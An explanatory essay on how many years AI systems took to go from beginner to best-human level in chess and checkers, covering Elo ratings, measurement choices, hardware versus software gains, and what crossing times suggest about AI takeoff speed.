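# How long AI takes to cross the range of human performance, and what that implies for takeoff speed

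## What crossing the human range means and how it is measured

In research on AI progress, the human range on a task is the span of performance from a human beginner to the best human. A beginner knows the rules of the game, or what the task requires, but has little practice. The best human is the best performer anyone has measured on the task. The crossing time is the number of calendar years between the first AI to perform at beginner level and the first to match the best human. An AI is superhuman at the task if it reliably outperforms that person under stated conditions.

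Chess is a simple example because Elo ratings measure players' strength. A beginner is rated around 800. The highest human rating as of 2020 was 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in May 2014. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), Katja Grace found a program at about 800 in 1957 and the first program rated above any human in 2006. The crossing time for chess is therefore about 49 years.

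Most estimates of this kind come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI is likely to develop. In October 2020 it published five pages, on chess, Go, English draughts (checkers), the video game StarCraft and image classification. It listed them as one project in its review of the year (AI Impacts, 2020). Grace was the primary author on the three board-game pages, and her colleague Rick Korzekwa on the other two.

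People are interested in these numbers mainly because of takeoff, the passage of AI as a whole from roughly human ability across most cognitive work to far beyond it. The speed of takeoff is how long that passage takes. A month would be fast and fifty years slow. In a list of the questions it works on, AI Impacts (2020) asked more loosely how rapid AI development is likely to be near human level. It also asked two narrower questions, whether progress will be abrupt around that point and how much AI that automates AI development will speed the work up. Some definitions of takeoff include speed. The textbook entry AI Safety, Ethics, and Society's *What is meant by AI takeoff?* describes takeoff as a rapid improvement that leads to superhuman capabilities across a broad range of tasks, which makes "slow takeoff" sound like a contradiction. A definition that leaves speed open is more useful here,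 since people disagree about how fast takeoff will be.

Some writers expected AI to go from the level of a weak human to that of the best human almost at once. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* traces this expectation to the view, defended by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that all humans sit in a narrow band of possible intelligence. On this view, AI would need little extra development to get from "village idiot" to Einstein. Tasks on which machines have already crossed the human range can be used to check this expectation.

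A crossing time is only a partial check on takeoff speed, because it covers a single task and ends at the level of the best human, while takeoff involves most cognitive work together and continues well past that level.

### Three intervals

AI Impacts divided the history of each task into three intervals. The first runs from the earliest program that attempted the task to the first at beginner level. The second is the crossing time. The third covers whatever progress came after machines passed the best human. For chess, the dates in Grace's page give this:

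| Interval | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt to beginner | 1957 | 1957 | about 0 |
| Beginner to top human | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Beyond top human | 2006 | still improving in 2020 | at least 14 |

The top row shows zero because the earliest complete chess program Grace could find seems to be the same one that supplied the rating of 800. If so, the first program that could play a whole game already played like a beginner. Grace warned that the sources for this are weak, and concluded only that the first interval probably did not last decades.

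The outer intervals provide scale. Forty-nine years is a long time to a person, but it could still be a small part of a task's whole history. If the human range were a narrow part of the possible range, one would expect machines to spend much longer below it, or much longer improving above it, than inside it. The third interval is harder to use for this comparison, because most of the tasks have no known ceiling and the interval runs to the date of writing. Draughts has a kind of ceiling, which is perfect play. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), Grace treated this as the end of progress, though she noted that a perfect program could still get better at punishing weaker opponents' mistakes.

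Some tasks do not fit the scheme. Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, the first automated systems already performed just below expert level, so there was no beginner-level system to count from. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that took up an AI Impacts research prompt, faced a related problem when it also tried to date when AI reached average human skill. For some tasks, developers had tested their programs only against experts. Nobody had tested an early poker program against novices, for example, so its standing among ordinary players is a guess.

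Gaps like this appear in the estimates as inequalities. Suppose a program certainly beat beginners by 1980, but an earlier one may have done so too. Then 1980 sets a maximum for the first interval and a minimum for the crossing time. If the end date is right, a poor early record makes the crossing look shorter than it was. Grace's choice of start date for chess also shortens the crossing. One unsourced chart put a machine above 1000 in around 1950, but she used the later date from a second chart, partly because its author seemed more reliable and partly to err on the side of a narrow human range.

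AI Impacts most wanted to measure how hard it is to build a machine with a given level of ability. Calendar years are a rough substitute, because ten years in which two hobbyists tinkered with a program count the same as ten years of well-funded work in a large laboratory.

### Who counts as a beginner, and who as the best

In games with a ranking system, the lowest rank can serve as beginner level. In Go, for instance, it is 30 kyu. For other tasks, researchers have to find beginners to test. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020), Korzekwa and his colleagues did the task themselves and asked a few friends to try it. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the test allows five guesses at what each one shows, with credit if any of the five is right. The five participants scored between 74% and 89%, and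 the paper used the median, 81%, as beginner level.

Korzekwa acknowledged that the five friends were not a random sample, and his choice of the median friend as the beginner greatly affects the width of the human range. The best score he had for a trained human was an error rate of 5.1%, or about 95% correct. The range is about 14 percentage points wide when measured from the median friend, but would be only about 6 points wide if measured from the strongest.

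The evidence for StarCraft was even thinner. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) took a beginner to be someone who had recently learned the game. He based his impression of when a program could first beat a beginner on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs.

The top of the range is also hard to define. People do not compete at labelling ImageNet photographs, so nobody knows how well a gifted person could do after years of training. The 5.1% error rate came from the better of two annotators who had learned many of the categories for a research project. Korzekwa called this "trained human" level in his text, but his table labels the same interval "beginner to superhuman". *AI Performance on Human Tasks* used the same 5.1% as the average human level, and reserved "superhuman" for a program with half that error rate. One annotator's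 result therefore marks the end of the human range for Korzekwa and the middle of it in *AI Performance on Human Tasks*. Anyone who compares crossing times from different authors should check how each defined the range before drawing conclusions from a gap of a year or two.

Even in chess, where the best human is easy to identify, the human record changes over time. When the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902 in 2006, the record was Garry Kasparov's 2851, and Carlsen later raised it to 2882. Rybka's rating exceeds both, so the crossing date is the same under either record. But AI can also raise the threshold it has to cross. Grace pointed out that the modern record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because the top players learn from them.

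### Under what rules

Humans and machines can attempt the same task under quite different conditions. StarCraft's built-in computer opponent can always see what the other player is doing, which the game normally hides, so Korzekwa did not count it as a fair attempt. The friends who attempted ImageNet had no time limit for looking at each photograph.

The best-documented dispute is over AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that beat two professional StarCraft players in December 2018. StarCraft rewards fast and precise control of many units at once. DeepMind said that AlphaStar acted at speeds similar to a human's. Many observers replied that it could control the game faster and more accurately than any person, and that this was why it won. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) thought the critics were mostly right but found the comparison harder than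 it looks. A program may reach the top of the human range at "win at StarCraft by any means the interface allows" years before it does so at "win at StarCraft with human hands". Neither version of the task is the single correct one, so an estimate has to state which it uses.

### One win or a higher rating

The last choice is what evidence marks the end of the crossing. The famous date in computer chess is 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion, under tournament conditions. Ending the crossing there would make the crossing time for chess 40 years instead of 49. Grace did not use that date, reasoning that winning a match does not show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. She used the later date when a computer had the higher rating.

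The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised, shows why this is a reasonable thing to do. It turns the difference between two ratings into a prediction. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then A's expected score in a game, in the form that the International Chess Federation sets out in FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

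A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, as in the Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae*. Expected score is the average a player should get per game over many games. It is not quite the same as the chance of winning, because draws also add to it. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5.

Now suppose A is 400 points ahead. Then (Rb − Ra)/400 is −1, and 10 to the power −1 is 0.1, so E = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. B's expected score is the remaining 0.09. Over a hundred games A should collect about 91 points, for example from 91 wins and 9 losses or from 82 wins and 18 draws. The ratio of the two expected scores is ten to one, which is why *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* describes a 400-point lead as making a player ten times more likely to win. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio by ten.

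The 400 itself is a convention. The US Chess Federation already treated 200 points as the width of one class of player, and, according to course notes in the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), Elo chose the divisor so that a lead of one class would give an expected score of about 75%. (The formula gives 76%.)

A single match is weak evidence of a player's position on this scale. A player rated 100 points below the opponent has an expected score of 0.36 per game and, ignoring draws, would win a six-game match about one time in eight. A rating based on many games against many opponents is much harder to reach by luck.

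The formula also indicates how wide the human range in chess is. It predicts that a beginner rated 800 would score about one point in every 160,000 games against a player rated 2882, a gap of 2,082 points. No one has tested this prediction, and the formula may be imprecise even for ordinary rating differences. FIDE acknowledged that real results had departed from its rating tables, and it compressed its rating list in March 2024 to bring the two back into line.

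A subtler weakness is that the formula uses only the difference between ratings. Adding 500 points to every rating on a list doesn't change the predictions. A machine's rating on a list of machines is therefore comparable to a person's rating on a list of people only if there are enough games between people and machines to put both lists on the same scale.

Where no common list exists, one can sometimes chain results together. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, again declined to treat the match as proof that the program was the better player. But a few months later, a new DeepMind version won 89 of 100 games against the version Ke Jie had faced. She argued that if the older version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the newer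 one would beat him more than half the time. Winning 89 games in 100 corresponds to a lead of about 363 Elo points, so Ke Jie could have equalled the new version only if he was about 363 points better than the version that had beaten him.

That is hard to believe, and the argument is good. But it assumes that an advantage over another program carries over in full to games against a person. This assumption is built into the Elo formula, and only games against people could confirm it.

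## Chess: about fifty years from beginner to champion

The 49 years for chess are the time between two ratings, and the later one is much better supported. It is Rybka 1.2's 2006 rating of 2902 from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which rates programs from the thousands of games they play against each other. The earlier rating, about 800 for a machine in 1957, comes from a graph in the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Robot* (1999), and Moravec gave no source for it. AI Impacts took the machine to be Alex Bernstein's program. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that Bernstein's program ran on an IBM 704 mainframe.

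Without Moravec's graph, the crossing still takes decades. MacHack, a mid-1960s program, was rated around 1500, which *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) gives as the level of an average club player. This rating doesn't depend on Moravec, because Luke Muehlhauser took it from a Computer Museum report for his 2011 history of computer chess ratings. It may be too high, since Thompson and colleagues record only one draw and four losses from MacHack's first tournament in 1967. But a program several hundred points weaker would still be better than a beginner. If machines had entered the human range by 1967, the crossing to 2006 took at least 39 years. If the unsourced chart is right that a machine was above 1000 in around 1950, it took about 56.

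### How steady the climb was

A rise from 800 to 2902 in 49 years is an average gain of about 43 points a year. Other records show a similar pace. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) collects several, including a 1994 estimate by the computer scientist L. Stephen Coles.

| Period | Points a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–2019 | 37.6 | Thompson and colleagues: games against people until 2006, then computer championships |
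| 1960–1994 | roughly 40 | Coles: best programs |
| 1985–2007 | 50 | Grace: year-end leaders of the SSDF list |
| 2006–2020 | 47 | AI Impacts: from 2902 to 3558 on the SSDF list |

*On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* calls the slope "strikingly linear", based on Muehlhauser's compilation. This partly repeats the earlier evidence, because Muehlhauser took many of his ratings from the same page of *Robot* that supplied the 800 figure. He also left out everything before 1965 and after 2008, and removed a few other entries to avoid clutter, though he said they were not outliers.

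Results against human players provide a check that doesn't rely on anyone's graph. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978. He won the bet by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4½ to 1½, according to the history slides *Chess and Informatics*. The program scored a quarter of the points, which under the Elo formula puts it about 190 points below him. If Levy's rating was still near the 2380 he had in the early 1970s, Chess 4.7 played at about 2190. Six games give only a rough estimate, but it is consistent with the next milestone. In 1981 Cray Blitz became the first program with a master's rating, usually 2200 or above, according to Kenneth Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. Programs began to beat grandmasters in 1988.

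Machines took 24 years to get from beginner to master and another 25 to pass the best human. The first stretch covers about 1,400 points and the second only about 700, which looks like a marked slowdown within the human range. The SSDF list shows no such slowdown, but it started from a low base. Its first leader, in 1984, was the Novag Super Constellation, a home machine with a 4 MHz processor and a rating of 1631. Cray Blitz, running on a supercomputer, had played at master level three years earlier. Some of the SSDF list's gain of 50 points a year must therefore come from cheap machines catching up with expensive ones.

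There were few sudden jumps. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no year between 1984 and 2018 in which the top SSDF rating rose by at least ten years' worth of ordinary progress. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth about four years. Grace traced it to the SSDF moving some programs to much faster computers at the same time as the program Deep Rybka 3 took the lead. The jump came two years after the crossing ended, so it doesn't affect the 49-year figure.

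### Whether 2006 is the right end date

The alternative figure of 40 years ends at Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. The machine first played him in February 1996. It won the opening game but lost the match 4–2, as the Internet Chess Club (2025) recounts. After an upgrade it won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. (Thompson and colleagues date the victory to 1996, which is the year of the match Kasparov won.)

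Deep Blue's score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of about 58 Elo points. If Kasparov had won one of the games Deep Blue won, the same calculation would have put the machine about 58 points below him. An analysis written after the match and quoted in Coding Horror's *Chess* still described the top computers and the top grandmasters as in balance, and its author saw no sign that computers were about to pull away. AI Impacts has not always used 2006. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* dates superhuman chess programs to 1997.

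I think the dates differ as much because of the computers as because of the standard of proof. Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 specialised chess processors, could examine 200 million positions a second. The SSDF tests programs on ordinary computers, and until 2008 its standard machine was a 1200 MHz Athlon. So the 49 years begin with one of the large computers of the 1950s and end with a home computer. The best available machine passed the best human sometime between 1997 and 2006, but nobody rated such a machine over enough games to identify the year. If Deep Blue's rating was about 2900, the best machines gained around 44 points a year from 1981 to 1997, and much of the apparent slowdown after master level disappears.

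The end date also depends on comparing ratings from separate pools of players, since Rybka's 2902 came from games against other programs and Kasparov's 2851 from games against people. Regan points out that even among people, ratings from the international federation and from national ones have diverged.

Chess programs, or engines, also show that separate rating pools can differ in the size of the gaps between players as well as in the overall level of ratings. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), by the LessWrong forum contributor hippke, compares two versions of the engine Stockfish. On the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), where many different engines play each other, Stockfish 13 was 379 points ahead of Stockfish 3. In the Stockfish team's own tests, which pit versions of the engine against each other, the gap was 631 points. An improvement that helps an engine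 a lot against a near-copy of itself can help less against a different engine, and perhaps less still against a person.

Errors in lining up the engine and human rating scales have a fairly small effect on the crossing time. Engines were gaining about 50 points a year when they passed the human record, so an error of 100 points would move that date by two years, and an error of 300 points would move it by six. The games against people that Thompson and colleagues collected for the years up to 2006 also imply that the climb took decades.

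The date also depends on how much time players have. The SSDF's games use tournament time limits, so 2006 applies to chess at that speed. Engines probably overtook people earlier in blitz, where each side has a few minutes and people make more mistakes. In correspondence chess, where players can take days over a move, people may have stayed ahead until well after Deep Blue. A strong human can use the extra time to follow a few promising lines very deeply, while an engine of the 1990s spent much of it on lines that a master would have dismissed. AI Impacts gave one date for chess and didn't try to separate these versions of the game.

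### Faster computers or better programs

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then evaluates the positions it reaches. A player usually has 30 to 40 possible moves, so the number of positions multiplies by that much with every ply (one move by one side). Most programs avoid much of this work by using alpha-beta search, which drops a move once it finds a reply that refutes it. Regan explains that this reduces the multiplier to about 6 per ply, provided the program examines the best moves first.

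A computer has to be about six times faster to look one ply further ahead. In the 1970s Ken Thompson (not the Thompson of the 2022 paper), who built the chess machine BELLE, measured how much each extra ply raised a program's rating by playing versions of BELLE against each other. Grace reports that he found a gain of about 200 points per ply for ratings between 1400 and 2000, and less above that.

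On these figures, hardware alone seems to explain the steady climb. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power chess programs used grew by 38% a year, or sixfold about every 5.6 years. A sixfold increase allows one extra ply, worth 200 Elo points, so ratings should rise by about 36 points a year, close to the 37.6 the researchers measured. In their statistical analysis, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, and differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings.

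The agreement is closer than it should be, because programmers were also improving their programs throughout this period. If software and computing power rise together, some of the software's gains will look like hardware gains when ratings are compared with computing power. Grace had already made a similar objection to a calculation by Levy and the computer scientist Monty Newborn, who attributed the gains of 1978–1989 to hardware at 200 points per ply. She found this implausible because it would leave roughly no software progress in eleven years. The best programs were also rated above 2000 for most of that time, and BELLE's results suggest that a ply added fewer points at that level.

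Comparing old and new programs on equal computers separates software gains from hardware gains. Grace made this comparison using published CCRL results. On the same hardware, Rybka 4.1 was about 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best engine in 2006.

Hippke ran a modern engine at the speed of old computers. The first attempt, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), concluded that Stockfish would have played at Kasparov's level on a 486 PC from 1994. For *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke repeated the work with better speed measurements. The experiment took Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, and played it against a copy with half the thinking time, then played that copy against one with half as much again, and so on through twelve halvings. Every fourth step looked like this:

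| Positions examined per move | Rating | Points lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 899 |

Each row has a sixteenth of the computation of the row above, but the last cut lowers the rating by about nine times as many points as the first. In this experiment, a doubling of speed was worth anywhere from 14 to 335 Elo points. The lower ratings may be somewhat too low, because copies of one engine were playing each other, which can exaggerate gaps.

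With the improved measurements, Stockfish 8, a 2016 program, reached Kasparov's level on a good home computer of 1997. Home computers running the programs of their own day didn't reach that level until about 2006, so the 2016 software could have reached it about nine years earlier with no change in the hardware. Hippke warned that matching computer speeds to years could be off by a factor of a few, and that programmers could probably have got more out of the old machines by adapting Stockfish to them.

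The reverse experiment, running an old engine on a new computer, was harder. Hippke began with Rebel 6.0, one of the strong engines of the 1990s, on a modern machine. It lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish, so the results couldn't show how much weaker it was. Hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as the newer one. Over those eight years, good home processors became only about 8 times faster at running Stockfish. Eight times the computation gained Stockfish 3 about 189 points, which is half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on the CCRL list, or 30% of the 631-point gap from self-play. Hippke concluded that hardware explained 30–50% of the progress and better algorithms 50–70%.

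The problem with these percentages is that the CCRL adjusts thinking times to a standard computer, so the 379 points should already exclude most of the effect of faster hardware. Dividing the hardware's 189 points by 379 therefore doesn't give the hardware's share of all progress. Counting doublings is simpler. The hardware doubled three times and the software gain was worth five doublings, so software contributed five of the eight, or a little over 60%, which is within hippke's range. All the games were very fast, at 30 seconds or less, and the split could differ at tournament speed.

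*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) converts Stockfish's rating gains into equivalent computation with a formula in which a gain of ΔE points multiplies efficiency by exp(ΔE/143), so a doubling is worth about 99 points. The gap between Stockfish 3 and 13 is 379 points in one rating pool and 631 in another, which the formula converts to factors of 14 and 83, on either side of the measured 32. The choice of rating pool alone can therefore change an estimate of software progress about sixfold. The same data show a jump in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network.

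Even a perfect version of these experiments would leave some progress hard to credit to either hardware or software. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021) offered prizes of up to $10,000 for tests that would separate the effects of bigger computers, better software, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Regan describes an example of such adaptation. Programmers had discussed storing the board as strings of 64 bits, one for each square, since the late 1950s, but the method became clearly the best choice only when processors could handle 64 bits at once. An old engine lacks such adaptations, so software progress looks larger when old and new engines are compared on a new computer than when they are compared on an old one.

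Christiano wanted the numbers as evidence of how fast AI software might improve if research on it expanded massively. He chose chess for its long history and consistent measurements. One reply to his post objected that a long history implies unusually slow progress, and that picking a field with a smooth record leaves out fields where most of the progress came from one breakthrough. I find this a persuasive objection to generalising from chess, but it doesn't weaken the chess estimate itself.

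### Since 2006

Chess engines kept improving well past the human record. AI Impacts gives two figures for how long, about 11 years in the summary at the top of its page and at least 14 in the text below. The second figure was right when the page appeared in 2020, since engines were still improving then, with the top SSDF rating rising from 3529 in 2019 to 3558 by July 2020. Eleven years would end in 2017, the year of a paper on DeepMind's AlphaZero that the page also cites, and the summary may date from an earlier draft. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) extends the data to 2023, but it also relies on SSDF ratings, so it isn't an independent check.

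Engines were still improving in 2026. On a rating list kept by the engine tester Stefan Pohl (2026), Stockfish 19 has a rating of 3905 and Stockfish 16, from June 2023, has 3811. That is a gain of 94 points on fixed hardware in a little over three years, or about 30 a year.

According to Pohl, the gap of about 1,000 points between Stockfish 19's 3905 and Carlsen's 2882 does not measure how much better engines are than the best human. He set the 3905 himself and measured the other engines relative to it, and he calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engine ratings no longer correspond to human ones. An engine's rating also depends heavily on the pool it is rated in. Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for variants of chess with altered starting positions.

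Engine ratings may not rise much further. Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, argues in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026) that no player will ever exceed about 4000. The article consists largely of a conversation with ChatGPT. Friedel reasons that chess is a draw with best play, so once an engine can always hold the draw, a better opponent can't win and pull further ahead. Most experts believe that chess is a draw, though no one has proved it. In Pohl's tests, 63% of games ended in draws, even though he uses openings designed to prevent them. The figure of 4000 is a guess, and one reader of the article put the limit at 3700 to 3800. Stockfish 18's rating of 4093 is already above both figures, so an Elo ceiling means little unless it specifies the rating list.

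## Checkers: decades with little research in between

AI Impacts estimates that machines took about 38 years to cross the human range in checkers, from 1956 to 1994. Hardly anyone worked on checkers for more than half of that time, whereas programmers worked on chess throughout the roughly 49 years that chess took.

Grace took most of her dates from Wikipedia, found discrepancies in its accounts, and called the data somewhat unreliable. Jonathan Schaeffer, the University of Alberta computer scientist whose program Chinook finished crossing the human range, wrote a much fuller history. He has a reason to play down earlier programs, since their weakness makes his own project look more impressive, but most of what he reports about them is match results and game records, which others can check.

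### Samuel's program and IBM's share price

Christopher Strachey wrote the first checkers program in his spare time at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and it first ran in July 1951. AI Impacts gives no estimate of how well it played. If it already played at beginner level, AI took 43 years to cross the human range.

Arthur Samuel of IBM began his program soon afterwards and demonstrated it on television on 24 February 1956. AI Impacts dates the start of the crossing to this demonstration, mainly because of a story that IBM's share price rose by fifteen points when the company showed the program to its shareholders. Grace said only that this "weakly suggests" beginner level, and even that may be generous, since an investor in 1956 could have been impressed that a computer played checkers at all.

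Schaeffer and Samuel himself provide better evidence. In the same passage as the share-price story, quoted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Schaeffer wrote that the program could easily beat novices. AI Impacts reproduced that sentence in a footnote but didn't rely on it. In his 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel rated one version of his program a "better-than-average novice". This version learned by rote, storing about 53,000 positions with the results of its earlier analysis so that it could in effect look further ahead when they came up again. Samuel also reported that a program could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat the person who wrote it, though this depends on how good that person was.

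So a program had reached beginner level by 1959 at the latest, and the crossing, which ended in 1994, took at least 35 years. AI Impacts gives a minimum of 33 years, with beginner level dated before 1961 in its table. Its text gives 1962 as the latest date, which would make the minimum 32.

### The win over Robert Nealey

In 1962 Samuel's program won a game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. IBM's *Research News* called him a former state champion and one of the foremost players in the country, but he didn't win the state title until 1966. He had not played in the major national events, and he apparently made his name by beating local players. *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) rates him at his peak as one class below master.

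The play was not very good either. On his 16th move Nealey gave up the last piece guarding his back row, which let the program get a king without giving anything up. (A king is a piece that has reached the far side of the board and can then move backwards as well as forwards.) According to an analysis Schaeffer ran with Chinook in the 1990s, the position was a draw until that move. Nine moves later the program made a bad mistake, which is praised as a masterstroke in Samuel's published notes, but Nealey missed the chance to draw.

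A rematch by post took more than five months. Nealey won one game and drew the other five. In 1966 the program played four games each against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were contesting the world championship, and lost all eight. (Schaeffer and Lake date these games to 1965.)

These results are still fairly good for a program about ten years old. Nealey and the program each scored 3½ points over seven games. If Nealey was a class below master and trying his best, the program had covered much of the human range by 1963, seven years after the television demonstration. Covering the rest took another 31 years. In chess, machines took 24 years to go from beginner to master. Seven games against one man are weak evidence, though, and Schaeffer and Lake suspect Nealey may not have taken the first one seriously.

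### Who worked on checkers after Samuel

The press reported that a computer had beaten a master, and many people believed that checkers was solved. In 1979 *Omni* magazine said that computers had been unbeatable at the game for several years. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* still describes Nealey as a checkers master. But Samuel apologised in letters for the confusion and admitted he didn't know how to make his program good enough to play the world champion.

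Experts believed it too. In *One Jump Ahead*, Schaeffer (2009) recalls that two colleagues asked him in 1988 what had happened to computer checkers. Schaeffer, by then an experienced chess programmer, answered that Samuel's program had eventually been good enough to compete with the best players, and that nobody cared about a children's game. A few years later, Canada's main science funding agency turned down his application for checkers research. When he asked one of its members why, the member replied, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

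According to the University of Alberta's history, researchers moved on to chess and largely ignored checkers for more than 25 years. The main exception was a program that Eric Jensen, Tom Truscott and Bruce Wright wrote at Duke University in the 1970s. On 7 May 1977 it played two games against Samuel's program, with the operators reading out the moves by telephone. Samuel wrote in *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match* (1977) that the Duke program seemed to have a possible win in both games when time ran out.

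That month it also played five friendly games against the grandmaster Elbert Lowder, whom Truscott considered roughly the second-best player in the world. It won one, drew two and lost two. Two points out of five corresponds to an Elo deficit of only about 70 points, but five friendly games are too few to show that the program was close to Lowder's level, and its one win came from a lost position. The Duke team accepted a $5,000 challenge match against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, but later decided not to play.

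Chess also drew effort away from checkers. According to Duke Magazine, Jensen and Truscott's checkers program became the basis for a 1977 overhaul of the Duke chess program. In a newsgroup discussion (Trissel and Truscott 1985), Truscott argued that the effort behind any one of the five leading chess programs would have been enough to produce a checkers champion, though the title would have been unofficial.

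### Chinook and Tinsley

Four years later Schaeffer tried it. He had worked on chess programs for a decade, but IBM was about to hire the team behind the strongest one, and he didn't expect to keep up. He thought he could win at checkers. His log for the checkers program begins on 2 June 1989, two days after a world championship for chess computers ended.

Chinook won its event at the Computer Olympiad that August. In 1990 it came second to Tinsley at the US Open without losing a game, which earned it a match for the world title. Tinsley lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, according to *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007).

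*A World Championship Caliber Checkers Program* (Schaeffer, Culberson and colleagues, 1992) reports that Tinsley beat Chinook 7½ to 6½ in an exhibition match in December 1990. Tinsley won the title match in August 1992 with four wins to Chinook's two and 33 draws. Chinook's score of 18½ out of 39 puts it only about 18 Elo points behind Tinsley, and one of Tinsley's wins was a forfeit.

The rematch began in Boston on 15 August 1994. It was to last 20 games, and Schaeffer had spent most of the previous two years preparing for it (Schaeffer 2019). The first six games were draws. Just before the seventh, Tinsley asked to see a doctor, and the next morning he resigned the match and the title because of his health. According to the University of Alberta's *Chinook vs. Tinsley*, Tinsley learned the following week that he had cancer. He died eight months after the match.

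AI Impacts ends the crossing here. Its table labels the interval "beginner to superhuman", but its text says only that Chinook was close to as good as the best player, which is right. Six draws are very little evidence that Chinook had gained on Tinsley since 1992, because 85% of games in the earlier match were drawn. At that rate, six draws in a row would happen about 37% of the time even if neither player had changed. In Deseret News' *Champion vs machine in checkers*, which covered the match, Tinsley still considered himself the better player, and Schaeffer said it was only a matter of time before the computer won.

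About a year after Tinsley's death, the American Checker Federation rated Chinook at 2712 and Ron King, the best living human on its list, at 2632. This is the closest equivalent to the rating test that Grace used for chess. By 1996 Chinook had lost only one of its last 242 games against the world's strongest players, and its developers retired it. No one can know whether it would have beaten Tinsley at his best.

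Uncertainty about the end date changes the estimate by only a few years. Chinook was nearly level with Tinsley in 1992, which would give a crossing of 36 years, and was clearly ahead of everyone still playing by 1996, which would give 40. Judging by one tournament, Chinook was better than all the other humans by 1990, so without Tinsley the crossing might have taken 34 years.

### What the solution of 2007 settled

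Schaeffer's team then set out to make the program perfect. In April 2007 they announced a weak solution of checkers. With perfect play the game is a draw, and the program can get at least a draw with either colour against any opponent. The solution is called weak because it gives a strategy only from the start of the game, whereas a strong solution would cover every position that can arise. An ultra-weak solution would have proved that perfect play leads to a draw without necessarily showing how to achieve it.

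Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, far too many to examine one by one. The team's computers worked backwards from finished games and recorded a win, loss or draw for each of the 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. Other programs searched forward from the opening until they reached positions in that database. Proving that a player can avoid losing requires considering every move by the opponent but only one good reply to each, so the forward search needed to examine only about 10¹⁴ positions, or roughly one in five million.

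If a human can't beat a program, the program is at least as good as that human in the sense that it never loses a match to them. By this standard, the crossing would have ended by 2007 at the latest, 51 years after Samuel's demonstration. But tournament players start from three opening moves chosen at random from a list, which had 144 entries in the 1990s, while the proof for the normal starting position needed only 19 openings. The proof therefore didn't guarantee that a program could draw from every opening a tournament player might be given.

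### Counting only the years of work

Chinook became a title challenger about a year after work on it began, reached its first title match after three years and took the title after five. Estimates of how many of the 38 years involved active work depend mainly on how one counts Samuel's work, which Schaeffer and Lake write continued "on and off" for over two decades. The Duke work lasted roughly three years if it ended around 1979, when the team decided against playing Tinsley.

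| Work counted from 1956 to 1994 | Years |
|---|---|
| Samuel until the Nealey game (6), Chinook (5) | 11 |
| Samuel until the 1966 games (10), Duke (3), Chinook (5) | 18 |
| Samuel into the early 1970s (16), Duke (3), Chinook (5) | 24 |

The middle figure seems the most reasonable. It includes the work that led to known results and leaves out Samuel's later years, when his program had fallen behind. None of the totals includes commercial programs such as Martin Bryant's Colossus, which was already strong when it competed in the first Computer Olympiads. The totals also count a year of one man's work at IBM the same as a year of work by a university team.

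Checkers took 38 calendar years but perhaps 18 years of active work. The gap exists largely because researchers wrongly believed the game was finished and put their effort into chess. Chinook used faster computers and better methods for searching game positions, which other people developed while checkers was neglected, so steady work from 1956 would not necessarily have produced a champion in 1974.

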